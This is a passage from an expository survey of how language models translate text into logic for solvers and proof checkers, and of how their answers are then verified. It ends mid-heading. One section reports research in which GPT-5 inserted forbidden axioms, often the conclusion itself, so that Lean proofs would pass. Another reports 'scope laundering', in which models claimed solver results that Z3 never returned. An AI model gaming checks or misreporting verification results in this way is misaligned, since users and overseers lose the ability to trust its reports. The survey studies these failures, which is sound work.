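To find out whether Ben may vote, the solver adds the opposite statement, ¬MayVote(Ben), and looks for a contradiction. Substituting Ben for x in the rule gives MayVote(Ben), which contradicts the added statement, so Ben may vote. For Ana, the solver finds no contradiction whether it adds MayVote(Ana) or ¬MayVote(Ana), because it has no statement about whether she has paid. The answer is therefore "uncertain".

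Now suppose the language model gets one connective wrong and writes "or" instead of "and":

∀x ((Member(x) ∨ Paid(x)) → MayVote(x))

Under this rule, being a member is enough, so the solver proves that Ana may vote.

| Question | Correct translation | With "or" for "and" |
|---|---|---|
| May Ben vote? | True | True |
| May Ana vote? | Uncertain | True |

Every step of the proof about Ana is valid. The solver never receives the English rule, so it can't detect that the formula means something else. The answer about Ben is still right, so a test that covered only him would miss the mistake. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) warns that this is a general weakness of judging translations by the answers they lead to.

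A mistranslation can also make a rule too weak. If the model wrote ∃x instead of ∀x, the rule would apply only to some unnamed person, and the solver could no longer prove that Ben may vote.

### Results from 2023

Logic-LM used different solvers for different kinds of problem, such as the theorem prover Prover9 for first-order logic and the constraint solver Z3 for puzzles from the US law school admission test. When a formula didn't run, the system used the language model's step-by-step reasoning in prose instead. LINC translated each problem ten times, ran Prover9 on every version and took the most common answer.

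With GPT-4 as the translator, Logic-LM raised accuracy from 70.6% to 78.9% on FOLIO, whose problems were written by experts, and from 35.1% to 43.0% on the law school puzzles. It lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 83.2% on PrOntoQA, which consists of simple artificial problems. LINC reached 98.3% on ProofWriter, which uses short computer-generated sentences, about 26 points more than GPT-4 reasoning in prose. On FOLIO, LINC scored 72.5%, compared with 75.3% for prose reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

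Olausson and colleagues also had the models write the formulas and then draw the conclusion without Prover9. This brought no clear benefit over answering directly, so LINC's gain came from the solver and not from writing the problem in logic.

On FOLIO, LINC's errors were mostly of the "too weak" kind. When it answered true or false, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for prose reasoning. But when the correct answer was true or false, it gave that answer only 60% of the time, compared with 75% for prose reasoning. One problem states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The translation never stated that Harry is a person, so Prover9 couldn't conclude that he gained knowledge. In another problem, the model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single property, so the solver couldn't derive that the man was German.

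Pan and colleagues describe the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", and their figures show how much depends on that condition. GPT-4's formulas ran for 79.9% of the FOLIO problems and gave the right answer for 80.4% of those. Having GPT-4 revise its formulas using the solver's error messages raised the share that ran to 85.8%, but the share of right answers among them stayed at about 80%. An error message can reveal a missing bracket or a misused symbol, but not a well-formed rule that has "or" where it needs "and".

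Some wrong translations can be detected from the solver's output. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4 draft several plans for translating each problem and write a program from each plan. It discarded programs that allowed none of the multiple-choice answers or more than one, then took a vote among the rest. This method scored 78.4% on the law school puzzles, compared with 19.6% for Logic-LM without its fallback to prose and 37.8% for LINC. The check works because each puzzle has exactly one right option. A wrong translation that leaves exactly one option still passes, and most questions outside exams don't come with a list of options.

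### One model for both steps, or two stages

A stronger model can translate a problem and prove the conclusion in one pass, but a model that does both could, when it can't find a proof, change the translation until the proof becomes easy. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested for this with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 203 FOLIO problems and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, another set of multi-step logic problems. They ran every condition three times.

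The models wrote in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Unlike with Prover9, the language model in these experiments has to write the proof itself, and Lean only checks it. Lean also accepts any statement that the model labels as an axiom. If the model adds "Ana may vote" as an axiom, Lean will accept a one-line proof that Ana may vote.

In the one-pass version, the model wrote the axioms, the conclusion and the proof together. In the two-stage version, it first wrote the axioms and the conclusion, with a placeholder for the proof. A second call to the same model had to fill in the proof without changing anything else. In both versions, the model could revise code that Lean rejected, with a limit of three attempts in all. The table shows the FOLIO results.

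| Model and design | Lean accepted the code | Correct, of accepted | Correct when answering true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one pass | 98.2% | 85.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5, two stages | 81.6% | 69.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one pass | 94.6% | 86.6% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, two stages | 85.7% | 76.4% | 78.2% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both did worse when the work was split into two stages. The accuracy figures leave out code that Lean rejected, which was more common with two stages. If rejected code counts as a failure, GPT-5's accuracy falls from about 84% to 57% and DeepSeek-R1's from 82% to 65%. On Multi-LogiEval, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 59.1% for GPT-5 and from 70.5% to 65.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

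Kim and colleagues found little sign of cheating when the models worked in one pass. They also told the models to prove a particular answer, right or wrong, and in some runs hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure when the assigned answer was wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, as judge, examined 124 wrong answers from the one-pass runs and classified 95 of the translations as faithful. In runs with the hint, 17 of the wrong answers (35%) rested on unfaithful translations, compared with 12 (16%) in runs without it. The hint may have had some effect, but these counts are small.

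### Added axioms and altered premises

In the two-stage setup, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, despite instructions not to. Kim and colleagues excluded two of these runs because the problems contained errors, and the judge classified the other 105.

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| General knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented statement | 13 |
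| A statement that contradicts the others | 12 |
| Something else unfaithful | 2 |
| A faithful addition | 2 |

Adding contradictory axioms works as well as adding the conclusion itself, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort. On problems where it did so in some runs but not others, the runs with added axioms averaged 2.06 proof attempts, and the others averaged 1.31.

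DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs, but its translations could already be wrong when the second stage received them. One FOLIO problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo with those Olympics. GPT-5 correctly translated the premise as a statement about a place and couldn't reach the conclusion. It then added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the Olympics, making it identical to the conclusion. It noted in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. It gave the expected answer, "true", and the judge missed the mistranslation.

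A simple program can find GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage. That comparison misses the error in DeepSeek-R1's proof about the Olympics, because the axioms never changed. The number of such errors is unknown. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found six subtle errors it had missed and some false alarms.

The added axioms can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, since DeepSeek-R1 added almost none and still lost 10 points on FOLIO. In the two-stage runs, most of the wrong "true" or "false" answers were to problems whose right answer was "uncertain" (90 of 111 for GPT-5 and 55 of 72 for DeepSeek-R1). In one pass, GPT-5 made only 13 such errors and DeepSeek-R1 only 12. The instructions may have contributed, because the one-pass prompt included an example with the answer "uncertain", whereas the second-stage prompt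 told the model to replace the placeholder with a valid proof and showed only a successful one. The two-stage runs therefore differed from the one-pass runs in how strongly the prompt pushed for a proof, as well as in how the work was divided.

The separation was also weak. According to the paper's description, the second stage still received the original English problem, though the prompt template in its appendix contains only the Lean code. A model with the English text can work out the expected answer and add whatever the formal version lacks. The second stage also had no legitimate way to repair a bad translation, because it couldn't send the problem back to the first. In LINC, Prover9 receives only formulas and can't add axioms of its own, but LINC would still have accepted DeepSeek-R1's version of the Olympics problem. The experiment is good evidence that an instruction is a poor way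 to enforce a boundary between stages, but it doesn't show that a boundary enforced by software would lower accuracy.

### Contracts and solver results that no solver produced

The problems in FOLIO are short and fairly tidy. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) used clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. The system had to decide whether a statement H follows from a clause P, contradicts it or does neither, in which case it is neutral. H follows from P if P ∧ ¬H is impossible, and contradicts P if P ∧ H is impossible.

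The team had to relabel an existing set of contract questions because its labels reflected how lawyers read contracts rather than what strictly follows. The most common change, in 71 cases, was from "follows" to "neutral". For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This rules out purposes not stated in the agreement only if we also assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Even with written definitions, two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

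The table compares three ways of answering. In the middle column, the model translated the clause into logic and then reported a result itself. In the last column, the Z3 solver ran the model's code.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reports the result | Z3 runs the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
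| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |

The fifth model, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, did worse than these four in every column. Only Claude did better with the real solver than when answering directly. Broken code is part of the reason. After three rounds of corrections, 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs and 15.6% of Qwen's were still unusable, while all of Claude's worked. Leaving out the unusable programs raises DeepSeek's score to about 59% and Qwen's to 57%, still below their scores when answering directly.

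The solver did make Claude more cautious. When Claude answered directly, it wrongly treated a neutral statement as following from the clause in 20.3% of all cases. With Z3, this fell to 3.9%. LINC had also produced fewer unsupported conclusions.

Models also invented axioms. In one example, a clause required either party to return all materials on request, and the question was whether the recipient could keep some confidential information after returning or destroying it. The translation added permissions, duties to return material and clauses that survive the end of the agreement, none of which appeared in the text. This was partly due to the prompt, which included an instruction to state the assumptions of the legal context explicitly. A solver often can't conclude anything from a contract without such assumptions, but adding them may make the result depend on a term that neither party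 agreed to.

In the middle column, the prompt told the models to classify the clause by running the solver. All five sometimes reported that a statement followed or was contradicted when Z3, run on the same code, returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". It occurred in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% excluding invalid code). A reader would mistake such an answer, which came from ordinary text prediction, for a formal result.

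The results the model reported were nevertheless more accurate than Z3's real output. A model can fill a gap in its own formulas by reasoning informally, while Z3 can use only what the formulas contain. Predicted results may be acceptable if the user wants the most probable answer, but they defeat the purpose of a solver, whose guarantee applies only to conclusions it actually derived. A simple remedy is to have ordinary software run the solver and pass on its output, so that the language model never has to predict it.

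### Sentences with more than one correct translation

A checker could compare each translation with a correct formula, but many sentences don't have just one. "Every student read a book" can mean

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))

or

∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y)))

The first formula allows each student to have read a different book, and the second requires one book that they all read. If Ana read *Emma*, Ben read *Dracula* and neither read anything else, the first is true and the second false. English grammar allows both meanings, so only the context can show which the writer intended.

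The choice of vocabulary causes a further problem, which Brunello and colleagues illustrate with "Every student passed some exam". A translator can use a relation between students and exams, Passed(x, y), or a single property, PassedSomeExam(x), or it can introduce grades and define passing as getting a sufficient grade. All three versions can be correct, but the single property doesn't record which exam a student passed, and the solver can use another sentence about someone's mark only if the translation includes grades. The best translation of a sentence therefore depends on the rest of the text and on the questions users will ask.

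*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites an audit in which up to 48% of the sentences in collections used to test translators had more than one legitimate interpretation. A test that compares each translation with a single reference formula can therefore mark a correct translation as wrong.

### Checking the translation with a grammar

FOL-Proof independently works out the possible meanings of the English sentence and checks whether the language model's formula matches one of them, so it doesn't need a reference formula.

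1. A program checks that the formula is well formed.
2. The English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules written by hand, analyses the sentence. It can produce several analyses, and each leaves open the order of words such as "every" and "a".
3. Another program lists the orders that the grammar permits.
4. Fixed rules turn each resulting reading into a formula.
5. Z3 tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these readings.

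In the last step, Z3 searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. For the two versions of the club's voting rule, Z3 would find a member who hasn't paid and may not vote. This case satisfies the "and" version but violates the "or" version, so the formulas are not equivalent.

The system certifies a formula if it matches a possible reading of the sentence. It rejects a formula only after searching all the readings it can handle and finding no match, and it abstains if the search is incomplete. For "Every student read a book", it would accept either the formula where all the students read the same book or the one where each student may have read a different book.

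Clark and Katz tested this on three sets of logic problems with computer-generated sentences. Three small language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, translated the sentences, and a rule-based program derived the answers. The strict version answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. The comparison version used the first translation that ran, without checking its meaning.

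| Policy | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked: questions answered | 89.8% | 96.5% | 51.9% |
| Unchecked: correct, of those answered | 85.2% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Certified only: questions answered | 25.5% | 70.2% | 56.7% |
| Certified only: correct, of those answered | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The certified version gave about 23,600 answers with no errors, but it abstained on 74.5% of ProofWriter questions, 29.8% of RuleTaker questions and 43.3% of PrOntoQA questions. One uncertified sentence blocks the whole problem, so even a low failure rate per sentence can cause many abstentions. The ProofWriter problems that Olausson and colleagues used had about 19 premises each. If each premise independently had a 93% chance of certification, all 19 would pass in about 25% of problems.

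On ProofWriter, certification removed wrong answers to 13.3% of all questions but also removed right answers to 51%. It is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly four times as much harm as a right answer does good. On RuleTaker, that threshold is about 1.4 times. On PrOntoQA, certification both reduced wrong answers and increased right ones, probably because bad translations had often left the rule-based program unable to derive anything.

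Clark and Katz also built a test set of 2,000 longer sentences, each paired with a formula that was either correct or contained one deliberate error. FOL-Proof classified every formula correctly. The best language model judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. The judges were the same small models that did the translating, so the result doesn't show how a leading model would perform.

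### The narrow range of the grammar check

FOL-Proof's certificate shows only that the grammar permits a reading, which may not be the one the writer intended. When the language models translated sentences of the form "As are not B", FOL-Proof certified 42 formulas meaning that not every A is B, though English speakers would normally take such a sentence to mean that no A is B. In five other cases, it accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "Some A is not P".

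The system also checks sentences one at a time, so it can catch a mistranslated premise but can't supply a missing one. For example, it could confirm that both premises about Harry and *Walden* were translated correctly, and the solver would still lack the statement that Harry is a person.

The perfect score depends partly on adapting the system to each test. For example, the fixed rules must treat "the cat" as either one particular animal or a kind of animal, and the tests follow different conventions. Clark and Katz used a language model to help write a separate set of rules for each kind of material, and tried them on examples from the same tests. They didn't test how well FOL-Proof works on ordinary documents.

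The default version covers simple statements, negation, "every" and "some", and certain uses of "and", "or" and "if". It excludes most relative clauses, pronouns that refer to earlier sentences, and verbs such as "may" and "must", and it does not fully handle time. So it would probably abstain on the club's voting rule and most of the contract clauses that Wang and colleagues used.

FOL-Proof can certify only sentences that its grammar and rules can turn into formulas. For these, the language model mainly chooses among the permitted readings. Clark and Katz asked a model to repair 500 rejected translations. It fixed 4.8% when told only to try again, 22.8% when given a short diagnosis, and 62.6% when shown the formulas derived from the grammar. But in that last case, the system had already produced acceptable translations without the model. FOL-Proof has to abstain on sentences that the grammar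 can't handle, which are the ones where a language model is most useful.

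## Checking the finished answer

Logic-LM and LINC use a solver to find the answer, but a solver can also check an answer that a language model has already written. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a tool that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025. It is meant for chatbots that answer questions about fixed rules, such as who qualifies for a refund, a mortgage or parental leave.

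### From a policy document to a verdict

AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* demonstrates the system with an invented airline. A customer at the airport notices a misspelled last name on a ticket and asks whether to submit the correction there. The airline accepts such corrections only by email, within 24 hours of purchase. The system handles the case in four steps.

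1. A language model turns the airline's policy document into variables, each with a written description, and logical rules that connect them.
2. A person reviews the rules, which the system can display in structured English. The system also generates scenarios, and the person marks whether each one could happen under the real policy.
3. When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, separating the premises from the claim.
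4. A solver tests whether the claim follows from the rules and the premises.

A simplified version of the rule would be

Allowed ↔ (Method = email ∧ Hours ≤ 24)

where ↔ means "exactly when" and Hours is the time since purchase. In the demonstration, the chatbot's answer is that customers can change names at any time, even in person at the airport. The premise is then Method = in person, and the claim is Allowed. Under the rule, Allowed is false for any method except email, so the verdict is "invalid". The system also returns the rule involved and a change that would make the claim valid, here submitting the correction by email. The chatbot can use this feedback to rewrite its answer.

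*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by the system's developers An, Bayless and colleagues, defines seven verdicts. The examples below are invented to fit the airline's rule.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | You bought the ticket ten hours ago, so you can correct it by email |
| Invalid | The opposite of the claim follows | You can correct it in person |
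| Satisfiable | Neither follows | You can correct it by email (no time given) |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | Since the airport desk can correct it, you needn't send an email |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | They can change it (with no sign of who "they" are) |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text | It is sunny at your destination |
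| Too complex | The text is too long to process | A reply with hundreds of claims |

Only "valid" counts as approval. To guard against mistranslation, three language models translate each answer separately, and a solver compares the results. By default, all three must agree.

The result depends heavily on how the variables are described. AWS warns that if the description of "full-time" mentions only working more than 20 hours a week, the system may not connect it with a customer who writes "I'm a full-time employee".

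### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the general release without defining "verification accuracy". The first version of the technical paper, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, followed three months later. It reported more than 99% for a different measure, which the team calls soundness:

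soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions

An and colleagues measured the system's soundness on questions about policy documents whose answers hold only under certain conditions. They used 377 correct answers and 186 faulty ones, most of which they made mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing the conclusion. The system judged every answer three times. It wrongly approved a faulty answer in 10 of its 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%.

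When the answer was correct, the checker approved it in only 169 of 1,131 decisions (15%). Across all answers, correct and incorrect, 42.4% of its decisions were right. Approving every answer would have scored 67%.

A checker can reach high soundness by approving very little, and one that approves nothing scores 100%. Amazon's system approved 179 answers. A checker that approved 179 at random would on average approve 59 faulty ones and still score 96.5%. A customer who receives an approved answer would care more about how often approvals are wrong. Of the system's 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. A third of the answers in this test were faulty, so that rate would be lower for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes.

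| Checker | Soundness | Faulty answers approved | Correct answers approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 99.9% | 0.2% | 6.6% | 37.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| Three language model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 5.4% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning first | 97.1% | 8.8% | 55.0% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares several sampled answers) | 93.0% | 21.1% | 86.3% | 83.8% |

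Amazon's system made 39 fewer wrong approvals than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 453 fewer correct ones. Its strictness is therefore worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than about 12 times as much harm as a correct one does good. An and colleagues argue that this is true in regulated industries, where a chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to an employee. On policies from six businesses, up to three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The same system decided which revised answers to approve, so the increase isn't independent evidence that those answers were correct.

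Nobody had reviewed the rules used in the main test, although review is supposed to be part of the process. In a separate study of Ryanair's refund policy, spending several hours reviewing the rules raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to none out of 18. The test was small, and the reviewers had used some of its questions while correcting the rules.

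The review uncovered problems that a solver can't settle alone. The policy begins by refusing refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions much later, including passengers the airline refused to board. The language model had turned both passages into absolute rules, so a question about such a passenger got the verdict "impossible". Another sentence offers a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether people who flew anyway qualify, and only the airline can decide that.

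### Formulas that are safe to enforce

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) looked for such ambiguities by having a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formulas five times. A solver compared the translations and found that they weren't all equivalent for 12 of the requirements. One of these gave a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C, and its translations differed on whether exactly 33 and exactly 40 were allowed. After the model rewrote the 12 requirements, all the translations agreed. Agreement shows that the new wording is clear, but an engineer still has to confirm that it sets the intended limits.

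The solver was more useful for correcting answers once the rules were fixed. On 65 questions about what the machine must do, 55.4% of the model's first answers passed the solver's test. Telling the model which requirements it had violated raised this to 80.0%, and also giving it a specific situation in which the answer failed raised it to 98.5%. These figures measure agreement with the formal rules, so they can be high even if a rule was mistranslated.

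Translations can also agree on the solver's result and still be wrong. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 language-model translations. Of these, 260 gave the same solver result as a reference formula but were not equivalent to it. The researchers scored each checker by how often it ranked an equivalent translation above one of these 260, so guessing scores 50%. A vote among five attempts scored 86.3%, and a model trained on solver-labelled examples scored 96.1%. On a smaller set, translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the original scored only 57.8%.

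In November 2026, Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, proposed asking a language model narrower questions. Their example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model might propose three formulas:

- The two computers must prove their identities to each other, and the request must carry a signed token that authorises payments.
- The two computers must prove their identities to each other.
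- The request must carry any valid credentials.

Each formula is looser than the one above it, and a solver can prove this order. An engineer enforcing the rule needs a formula at least as strict as the intended meaning, because a looser one would let violations through. The search starts with a strict formula that the language model accepts as sufficient. It then queries the model only about the extra cases the next formula would allow, which here are requests from identified computers without a payment token. If the service handles credit cards under a standard that requires proof of payment authorisation, the model should reject those cases, and the search stops at the first formula.

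Experts judged the results for 20 security rules at AWS, where both researchers worked on the method. The search chose a safe formula every time. Taking the most common translation gave an unsafe formula in five cases. Asking the same model whether each whole formula was strict enough also failed in five cases, and the model rejected every candidate in another six.

Zero failures in 20 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Acar and Goldweber's proof that the search is safe also assumes that the language model never wrongly accepts a step. On 152 further statements, they confirmed three unsafe choices, but there may have been more because they inspected only the cases that another language model had flagged. Their method reduces how much the language model has to judge, but no solver can check its remaining judgments about what the English means.

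### Checkers that are language models

Most checkers use a language model, not formal logic, to compare the answer with documents. This works for any subject and doesn't require anyone to write rules first. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with several such checks. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters first answers from memory, and the system splits the answer into single claims and rates its confidence in them. If confidence is low, it searches trusted sources for the subject, then the open web if necessary. It discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and compares each claim with the evidence. If the support is too weak and no sources remain to search, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

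Even after all these checks, the documents supported between 78.8% and 86.4% of claims in factual answers from four of the five question sets. On the fifth set, which asks for exact statistics, the documents supported 66.9%. Haque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to short answers, where a small difference in units or dates can count against a large share of the claims.

The pipeline also tended to accept false premises. When one question assumed that the footballer Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup, the system found reports of his 2022 victory and confirmed the second title, although it was his first. Comparing claims with documents is a poor defence against this error, because the documents do support the 2022 win, and the wrong count came from the question. Lexis+ AI had made a similar error when it accepted that the fictional Judge Wilgarten had written opinions.

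A separate judge, Google's Gemma 3, preferred Llama's unaided answer on 65 of the 650 questions. About 14 of these involved an accepted false premise. Haque and colleagues recommend checking before the search whether a question is answerable, but they didn't build or test this step.

### Mistakes that the writer and checker share

In Haque and colleagues' pipeline, the same Llama model writes the answers and does most of the internal checking. If it has learned a popular myth as fact, it may write the myth and then rate it as reliable. Two different models can also make the same mistake, because they learned from much of the same text or received the same misleading document.

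In an example from An and colleagues, a chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this isn't enough to visit a park in the low season. Seniors get 40% off the low-season price of $37.50, then pay a $10 fee and 10% tax, for a total of $35.75. But visitors can also buy credits worth a dollar each for 60 cents. Using credits limits the discount to 25%, which raises the price before tax to $38.125. If the visitor pays $15 of that with credits costing $9, the total with tax is about $35.34, so $35.40 is enough.

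Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer. Both noticed the credits but dismissed them on the grounds that the smaller discount would make the visit more expensive, so a second opinion from the other model would not have helped. The solver found the combination that works and returned "satisfiable", so the answer was not approved.

A checker catches fewer errors when it shares the writer's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a writer gets 10% of answers wrong and a checker misses a tenth of errors. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of answers are wrong but approved. If the checker shares half of the writer's mistakes, it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so the figure rises to 0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5%.

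Amazon's results suggest that the translations often fail together. With a single translation, its system approved faulty answers in 27 of 558 decisions. If three translations failed independently at that rate, all three would be expected to fail together less than once in 558 decisions, but requiring three matching translations still left 10 wrong approvals. Some may come from mistakes in the rules, which all three translations use, and others from similar misreadings of the answer.

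In another experiment, An and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 revise answers up to ten times, using feedback from a checker. When the checker was also Claude Sonnet 3.7, it approved 42.0% of the original answers and 99.8% after the revisions. The set included 14 questions that the source documents couldn't answer, and Claude eventually approved an answer to every one. A panel of three language model judges approved answers to nine of them, and Automated Reasoning checks approved an answer to one.

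Repeated revision, as well as shared beliefs, could explain Claude's result. It gives the writer ten chances to find wording that the checker accepts, so even a checker with different beliefs may eventually approve an error. Two checkers that used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 also approved all 14.

### Proofs verified in Lean

Separate checking has worked best in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, is 17 million lines long in the proof language Lean, too many for anyone to read. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*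 (2026).

A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that this rule-following program works very differently from a statistical language model. The two are therefore unlikely to share mistakes. The kernel can have bugs, but programmers have written versions in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. For the Riemann hypothesis, the organisations used several checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

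This works because mathematicians can often state a theorem precisely before anyone has proved it. Once the Lean statement is right, it doesn't matter how the language model found the proof or whether anyone can follow it, because the kernel rejects any invalid step. When Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one line that states the theorem. With a refund policy, by contrast, most of the work is interpreting the rules, and the deduction that follows is often short.

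*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, examines the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI warned that some of the papers without it could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the checked papers are more reliable, because a single sign error led to all three withdrawals.

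### What a person must still check in Lean

The main task is to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This plausible statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than intended would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

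The statement may also rely on many definitions. Axiom, an AI company, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To be sure what the theorem states, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. Mathlib's definitions are safer because human experts have checked them.

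Sometimes the Lean code proves a different result from the one in the paper's title. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so readers have to check which result it proves.

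Someone must also compile the code, confirm that the proof uses only accepted axioms, and check it with a second kernel. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes applying these tests to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

Even a complete Lean proof of the right theorem doesn't validate the written proof that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper. A model told to produce code that compiles can change the argument until the code compiles.

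Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The evidence for the theorem is therefore the Lean code. A mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its steps still has to check it by hand.

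## Reasoning first and writing second

A checker works on an existing answer, but a designer can also have the system decide what an answer will say before writing it. Search planners and logic solvers do part of this, but in the three designs described here, neural networks produce both the content and the wording.

### A knowledge sentence before the reply

*Reason first, then respond* (Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues, 2021) describes Knowledge to Response (K2R), a chatbot made of two language models. The first reads the conversation and writes a sentence of relevant knowledge. The second reads the conversation and that sentence, then writes the reply.

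The team trained both models on conversations in which one speaker could consult Wikipedia and marked the sentence each reply was based on. The knowledge model was the RAG-Token system from 2020, and the reply model was BART without retrieval. For comparison, RAG-Token and BART each wrote replies directly. Expert annotators judged 100 replies from each system.

| System | Hallucinated | Knowledgeable | Engaging |
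|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 64% | 32% | 52% |
| RAG, reply in one step | 16% | 94% | 66% |
| K2R | 7% | 92% | 53% |

Retrieval accounts for most of the drop in hallucination, and the separate knowledge step accounts for the last nine points. K2R was also less engaging than one-step RAG. With only 100 replies per system, the nine-point difference and the difference in engagement are both about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce.

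The separation also let the team swap in a question-answering system as the knowledge model without retraining the reply model. That system answered 46.7% of Natural Questions correctly, but only 39.0% of K2R's replies contained the right answer, because the reply model omitted the supplied answer 24% of the time. Generating 30 candidate replies and choosing the first that contained the supplied answer raised the 39.0% to 46.3%.

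Human raters judged K2R's replies more knowledgeable than the question-answering system's bare answers in 66.1% of comparisons, even though the replies used that system's answers. The raters' explanations suggest they preferred longer, more detailed answers, so such ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

### When the knowledge sentence is wrong

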